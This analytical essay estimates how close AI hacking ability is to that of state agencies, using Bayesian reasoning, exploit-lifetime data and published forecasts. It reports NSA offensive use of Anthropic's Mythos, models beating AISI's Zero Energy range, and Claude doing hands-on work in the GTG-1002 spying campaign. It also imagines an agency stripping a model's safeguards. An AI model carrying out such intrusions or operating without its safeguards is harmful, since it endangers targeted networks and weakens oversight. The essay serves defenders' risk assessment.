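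The two headline figures don't fit together neatly either. If exploits died at a constant rate and lasted 6.9 years on average, the share lost in the first year would be

1 − e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 13.5 percent

That is more than twice 5.7 percent. The lifetime comes from a statistical model of the 127 exploits, while the yearly rate is a median for one-year periods, so neither figure can replace the other.

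Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, disputed the long lifetime when the study came out, putting the average at about one year and the maximum at three, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. The difference may be partly due to who made the exploits, since those that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, close to Brown's figure.

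RAND researchers who later modeled cyber weapons for the US Marine Corps struggled to find enough reliable public data on how long zero-days last. The 2017 figures therefore remain useful as a record of one skilled team before modern AI, but they are a poor forecast for 2026.

### The case that the lead has shrunk

Many states now buy their tools from brokers or contractors such as Trenchant. A private company may therefore have an exploit before any of its government customers do, and several of those customers may use the same exploit.

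DarkSword, a chain of iPhone exploits, shows how quickly such a tool can spread. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) dates its first known use to early November 2025, when attackers targeted people in Saudi Arabia through a website made to look like a Snapchat service. Later that month, Google saw PARS Defense, a Turkish spyware vendor, use it in Turkey. A suspected Russian spy group was using it against Ukrainians by December, and another PARS Defense customer used it in Malaysia in January.

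DarkSword combined six vulnerabilities and could take complete control of an iPhone. Google told Apple about the vulnerabilities in late 2025 and publicly described DarkSword on March 18, 2026, about four and a half months after its first known use. Less than a week later, anybody could copy a version of the code from GitHub, according to Android Authority's *A severe iPhone exploit is now public, and anyone can use it* (2026).

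By then Apple had patched the flaws, so the leak gave the public an n-day tool. It was still useful, because about a quarter of active iPhones and iPads ran vulnerable versions. In August, *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых групп* (Antipov, 2026) reported that seven or eight independent groups were using the leaked code. An analyst at the security company Recorded Future told CyberScoop that attacks on iPhones had been so expensive that they were largely limited to states.

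Nobody has publicly established who wrote DarkSword. Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026) calls it "probably government designed", which is an expert's guess. Google found signs that the code was older than November. One version didn't account for an iPhone update that was already two months old, so its author probably wrote it before that update. The gap from creation to publication may be well over four and a half months.

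Hundreds of documents from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, were leaked online in February 2024 and suggest that much state hacking isn't very advanced. They included sales material for fairly ordinary spying tools and lists of foreign government victims. American prosecutors later said the company charged Chinese agencies roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Even the higher price is less than 1% of the $10 million that RAND allows for a standard operation by a leading state.

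If AI models can do i-Soon's kind of work, they can already replace part of what states pay for. That work is much easier than matching what a state's best team can do. A government that pays contractors for access to one inbox at a time may still keep its hardest targets for its own staff.

### The case that the lead persists

Every case in the table is a secret that came out. Suppose an agency made two discoveries in 1990. Outsiders published one in 2000, and the other is still secret in 2026. An observer who knows only the published one will calculate an average lead of ten years, but the true average is already at least 23:

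(10 + 36) ÷ 2 = 23

Recent gaps also look short because operations that are still secret aren't in the record yet. Of the operations that states began in 2023, the public can know in 2026 only about those exposed within three years, and one that stays hidden for ten years won't enter the record until 2033. DarkSword's short gap is therefore weaker evidence of a trend than it seems next to the Equation Group's 14 years.

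The public record is also skewed, because experts are more likely to catch a widely used exploit than one saved for a few targets. EternalBlue became public through a leak, and Kaspersky, a security company, noticed Triangulation partly because the attackers had targeted it.

Selection bias can also exaggerate states' lead. Writers remember the 16-year lead in differential cryptanalysis, but they don't write about a state that was two months ahead or behind. Agencies also don't announce the ideas they missed. The historical record therefore contains clear examples of long leads but doesn't provide a reliable average.

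The argument that states' lead has shrunk is strongest for ideas, since far more people now do security research in public, and for exploits that companies resell. It is weak for exploits that an agency develops itself, and the record gives no good reason to think that the lead has shrunk for undetected operations. Investigators discovered the suspected Russian group's use of DarkSword within months, but they had more evidence because other groups had used the same exploit chain.

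### Does the record carry over to AI?

A few mathematicians at an agency could get ahead of public knowledge about ciphers with pencils and some computing. A frontier AI model, by contrast, needs expensive chips and a large specialist staff, and private companies have built the strongest known models. An agency could have trained a better one in secret, but it would be difficult to hide the data center, the chip purchases and the absence of the researchers it hired.

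Officials' statements also suggest dependence on companies. In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). An agency with a far better model of its own would have less need to ask. This is only moderate evidence, because the NSA also has a key role in the government's voluntary testing program and would want to examine others' models anyway.

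An idea gap in AI is therefore more likely to begin inside a company, and the IBM case is the closest precedent. IBM learned something important, an agency asked it to keep the discovery secret, and outsiders took 16 years to catch up. AI companies have stronger reasons to publicize their results than IBM had, and their employees change jobs often. But a company could agree to withhold one dangerous technique while still announcing the model that discovered it.

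States could still keep a lead in exploits and operations by using the same models differently. An agency could give a model the agency's secret exploits to learn from, remove the safeguards and test it against real foreign networks, which companies can't legally attack. Its operators would learn which attacks trigger alarms, something they couldn't learn on AISI's unmonitored network. A public score for the model would then understate what the agency could do with it.

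### Government access to Mythos in 2026

Most public information about government use of frontier cyber models concerns Anthropic's Mythos models. It comes largely from unnamed sources, and several articles repeat the same original reports.

In April, Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, which about 40 organizations had access to at the time. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, which summarizes that report, adds that British intelligence services had access through AISI. Meanwhile, the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, was trying to exclude Anthropic as a security risk because the company refused to allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

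Accounts differ on how the NSA used Anthropic's Mythos model. Geo News' *Why is NSA using Anthropic's ‘Mythos' despite Pentagon ban?* (2026) reported that the agency was using it defensively, to search its own networks for flaws. By June 5 the Financial Times was reporting that the agency also used it offensively. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use, and the NSA could use it to break into networks in China or Iran. It was unclear whether those engineers took part in live operations.

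The June report is better evidence of the NSA's intentions than of its results. Nobody has published a confirmed case of Mythos breaking into a foreign network for the agency, or said how much of the work it did. The need for engineers on site suggests that turning a strong model into a useful tool for spies takes time.

Access depended on politics as well as security. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA, the American agency that helps protect civilian networks, got full access to Mythos Preview only in about the second week of June, some seven weeks after the first reports of NSA use. Later that month, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 because of White House limits, so for a time they had less access to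 a frontier model than the company that made it.

The NSA still had a head start over most outsiders. It was using Mythos Preview by April 20, at least five and a half months before vetted security workers could apply for access to Mythos models.

That kind of lead is short by historical standards. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* puts the best open models less than a year behind the frontier, which fits AISI's measurements. But an agency that gets each new model early can renew its head start several times a year. If it quietly enters a network during one of those periods, it may keep that access long after everyone else has the model.

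Much less is public about other states. China makes companies report software flaws to the government, so it could probably demand early access to domestic AI models too, though no public evidence shows whether it has.

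## How can the signals and their delays be combined?

Agencies hide their methods, so outsiders have to use public results to judge how close AI has come to matching the agencies. These results vary in reliability and arrive months apart, but Bayes' rule for updating odds can combine them into one estimate. The estimate still depends on guesses, but each guess is explicit, so readers can change any they disagree with.

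### Adding up the evidence

The rule multiplies the odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times likelier a result is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI offense is state-grade against fully patched browsers, which means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. A developer then announces an exploit chain, which the observer considers three times likelier if the claim is true. Later, an unconnected team reports a result with a ratio of 2. (The starting estimate and both ratios are illustrative.)

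0.25 × 3 = 0.75, or a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 43 percent

0.75 × 2 = 1.5, or a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 60 percent

The second step assumes that the two results are independent. If both came from the same model and the same developer, anyone who had seen the first would already expect the second. Suppose that, after the first result, the second would follow 90 percent of the time if the claim is true and 85 percent of the time if it is false. The ratio is then only about 1.06, and the estimate rises from 43 to 44 percent. (These percentages are also illustrative.)

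Much of the strongest evidence from late 2026 has this problem. OpenAI's browser and operating-system chains came from one model in one series of tests. The two Astra models' 23 successes on Zero Energy were all on the same network, so together they provide little more evidence than a single result would.

Failures to breach a system also count as evidence. Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. We can assume, again for illustration, that such a failure would occur 50 percent of the time with the capability and 95 percent of the time without it. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.53, which lowers a 60 percent estimate that the capability exists to 44 percent.

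This arithmetic becomes hard to do by hand when many signals are connected. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each circle represents an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. If two test results depended on the same model's skill, arrows would run from that skill to both results, so the calculation would not count it twice.

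Experts can supply missing figures, and Jackson and colleagues suggest treating each expert's guess as a small set of imaginary trials. If an expert expects 30 percent success and is as confident as someone who has watched ten trials, the guess counts as three successes in ten. If ten real trials then produce eight successes, the combined estimate is 11 in 20, or 55 percent.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds such a network from benchmark scores. Its experts estimate the chance of success at each stage of an attack given what happened at the stage before, which is more realistic than treating the stages as independent. But the model's estimate of losses stops rising once an AI system can solve certain hard tasks in two benchmarks, so the model can't be used to compare systems beyond that point.

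These methods still rely heavily on judgment. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends this by pointing out that America's nuclear regulator also uses expert estimates where it lacks precedents. The defense is fair, but outside experts can't inspect an intelligence agency the way nuclear engineers can inspect the plant they are judging. Jackson and colleagues apply their own approach to phishing, which is much easier to observe than a state's attack on a well-defended target.

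### What silence is worth

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a capability exists and that it doesn't. If it exists, there is a 40 percent chance that it would become public within six months. If it doesn't, there is a 5 percent chance of a false report. (All the probabilities about silence here are illustrative.) After six quiet months, the odds are

1 × (0.60 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.63, or a probability of about 39 percent

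Another six quiet months should lower the estimate by a smaller ratio than the first six did, because the first quiet period makes it likelier that anyone who has the capability is hiding it. Suppose the 40 percent is an average over two equally likely kinds of owner: companies, which would reveal the capability 80 percent of the time, and careful agencies, which never would. The second quiet period then lowers the estimate only from 39 to 37 percent, whereas applying the same ratio again would give 29 percent. Silence therefore can't rule out a capability that only a careful agency has, though it can nearly rule out one that companies would announce.

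A lack of new results is also weaker evidence when nobody is testing. While AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, for example, the lack of results from the institute was almost no evidence about the models. The disclosure rules have a similar effect. An exploit write-up usually takes two to four months to appear, so six months without one is evidence only about discoveries made in the first two to four of those months.

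### How much progress a delay hides

A test result describes the models that existed on the day of the test. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

progress missed = 2^(age of the evidence ÷ doubling time)

At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, evidence six months old understates the current task horizon by a factor of about 2.4, so a reported horizon of three hours would now be about seven hours.

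Another research company, Lyptus Research, measured a slower rate. Using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, it found that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The table shows how much the choice of rate matters.

| Age of the evidence | Doubling every 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | Every 5.7 months (Lyptus) | Every 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) |
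|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.1 times | 2.4 times |
| 10 months | 2.4 times | 3.4 times | 4.4 times |

The age of the evidence should be counted from when the ability existed, not from when someone tested it. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy between November 10 and 13 and published the result on December 1. AI progresses little in about three weeks. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on September 3, could also solve the network, so the public learned of the ability almost three months late. In that time, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.5.

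The correction fails in several situations. A test with no tasks longer than 12 hours can't show whether the trend continues beyond that. The token budget can also affect the result more than the date does. In Lyptus's tests, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, a difference as large as ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate. An observer who compares an old test with a newer one that used more tokens could easily attribute the effect of the extra tokens to a better model.

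Some skills may not follow the trend. Irregular found GPT-6 Astra hardly better at evasion than GPT-5.6 Sol, so multiplying an old evasion score by 2.4 would be a mistake. Defenses also change, so a model may handle tasks twice as long and still be no more likely to break into a phone whose maker has added a new mitigation.

Over several years, a slowdown in computing growth could matter most. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that time horizons grow in proportion to the computing used to train models. Using OpenAI's projection of its future computing, they estimate that models would complete tasks that take a person a month, with 80 percent reliability, seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. Their model excludes the possibility that AI improves itself quickly without more computing, and they call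 their experimental evidence limited. The projected delay is a good reason to distrust forecasts for 2030, but it hardly affects a six-month correction.

So far, recent models have exceeded the trend. AISI said in December that it had no evidence that the acceleration in hacking ability would slow down, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. But AISI calls its fitted curve "not a future prediction".

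### How published forecasts have done

AISI made one forecast that outsiders can check, predicting that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. The forecast was wrong, even though the NCSC's reviewers had found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI.

AISI misjudged when a model would beat a particular network, even though it follows the trend in models' abilities more closely than almost anyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that the latest models' abilities should not have surprised anyone who followed that trend. That may be true of average progress on narrow tasks, but AISI's error was about a specific network. The error is a good reason to give less weight to reviewers' reports that they found no way in, though one failed forecast doesn't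 prove that experts are always too cautious.

Other forecasts were so safe that we can learn little from them. The NCSC considered it almost certain (at least 95 percent likely) that AI would make cyberattacks more effective by 2027, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), but even modest help with phishing would make that forecast correct.

*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) offers a more useful forecast for 2026 to 2028, in which many criminals buy AI-enhanced services that speed up familiar methods, while few find new kernel flaws. The ARTEX and PaperCut attacks fit this forecast well, but the zero-day in MONAI Label goes slightly beyond it.

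Surveys of forecasters mostly ask about harm. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked when AI would first cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62 percent, and the chance that it would happen by 2031, if it happened at all, at 25 percent. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15 percent chance by 2031. Cyberattacks were among the causes forecasters mentioned most often, but the figure covers other causes too.

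The same experts expected the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to grow from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. Since they expected losses to more than double even with slow progress, a large rise would be weak evidence of state-grade AI. Espionage, such as secretly copying a ministry's letters, would not add to these losses.

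The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) drew 67 forecasters. The question covered attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before July 2026 and counted only those that used AI, caused serious disruption and were attributed to a state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that incident reports rarely show with confidence whether AI caused a change in attacks. A "no" outcome would therefore be very weak evidence that states lack the ability.

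### Writing a milestone in advance

Jackson and colleagues complain that many of the thresholds developers set for themselves depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which a company can interpret as it likes, and don't specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model. The better examples they found include a Meta threshold that refers to flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find, and an early OpenAI draft that proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later removed that figure, for reasons Jackson and colleagues could not establish.

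A milestone should specify the target, its defenses and their date, the human help allowed, the number of attempts and who verifies the result. Help Net Security notes that Zero Energy's machines had patches from before September 2026. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models could beat later patches. Loose wording can also distort a result after publication. For example, Mathur describes Zero Energy as "weakly defended", which was AISI's description of its earlier range.

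This milestone would test attacks on a hardened device:

> By the end of 2027, an AI system takes full control of a fully updated iPhone with Memory Integrity Enforcement switched on, using only a message that the owner does not open. Nobody helps the system after giving it the goal. It has three timed attempts at a public contest. The organizers supply the phone, judge the result and receive complete logs of the preparation, including failed runs.

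The next one would test attacks on defended organizations, including the ability to stay hidden:

> By the end of 2027, an AI system breaks into at least two of three real companies, with one attempt at each and no human help. Each company has more than 1,000 employees, has installed current patches and has agreed to the test. Its security team is on duty day and night and does not know the test date. The system starts outside the network, copies a marked file from a protected server and goes unnoticed for 30 days. A government institute chooses the companies, confirms the results and publishes them even if the system fails.

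Using three companies makes luck less likely. Suppose a weak system would succeed at any one company 10 percent of the time and a state-grade system 70 percent of the time. One success at one company would have a likelihood ratio of 7. Success at two or more of three has a ratio of 28, because the weak system would manage it only 2.8 percent of the time and the strong one 78 percent. (These success rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the three attempts are independent.)

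The phone milestone would probably come sooner and cost less to test, but it would leave out stealth. The company milestone is closer to what states do, but testing it would be slow and hard to arrange, and a failure might only mean the system was unlucky or badly prepared.

A bad milestone might read:

> By 2027, AI will be able to carry out sophisticated attacks on well-defended organizations with minimal human involvement.

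This wording doesn't settle whether the GTG-1002 spying campaign of 2025 already met the description. Some people could argue that it did, because Claude did most of the hands-on work. Others could reply that few of the intrusions succeeded and that people still approved the main steps.

### False alarms and staged results

Someone who watches many indicators will see false alarms. If each of ten independent indicators has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in six months (an illustrative rate), the chance of at least one is

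1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent

An observer should therefore decide in advance how much each indicator would change the estimate, and count the indicators that showed nothing as well as the one that made the news.

Staging makes an impressive exploit weaker evidence of the capability, because a developer without the capability could announce one too. Suppose, again for illustration, that a developer with the capability would announce such an exploit 90 percent of the time, and one without it would stage one 30 percent of the time. The announcement is then 3 times as likely if the developer has the capability, which raises a 20 percent estimate that it does to 43 percent. If an independent verifier cut the 30 percent to 5, the ratio would be 18 and the estimate would rise to 82 percent. On these assumptions, a good verifier strengthens the evidence more than several further announcements from the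 same developer would.

### When to act

How sure a defender needs to be depends on what each mistake would cost. If *p* is the chance that the capability exists, acting is worthwhile when

*p* > cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + net loss avoided by acting in time)

Suppose, for illustration, that a precaution costs $1 million and would save $9 million, after its own cost, if the capability exists. A company should take it at any probability above 10 percent, so the observer who began at 20 percent should already have acted. A precaution that costs $20 million and would save $30 million after its own cost needs a probability above 40 percent. If defenders used the same threshold for every decision, they would therefore be too slow to take cheap precautions or too quick to take expensive ones.

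Much of the British government's advice belongs in the cheap group. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) accompanied AISI's result. According to Diario TI, the agency told organizations to remove internet access that systems don't need, patch exposed systems within hours and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Most organizations would benefit from these steps even if AI progress stopped.

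Slow precautions have to start before the evidence is conclusive. The NCSC's Peter Haigh expects downloadable models to match the Zero Energy result during 2027. AISI now puts the gap between closed and downloadable models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. RAND allows up to 12 months for an AI company to reach RAND's security level 3. If a company needed all 12 months and started the day a closed model passed a milestone, it would finish five to eight months after attackers could download a model with the same skill.
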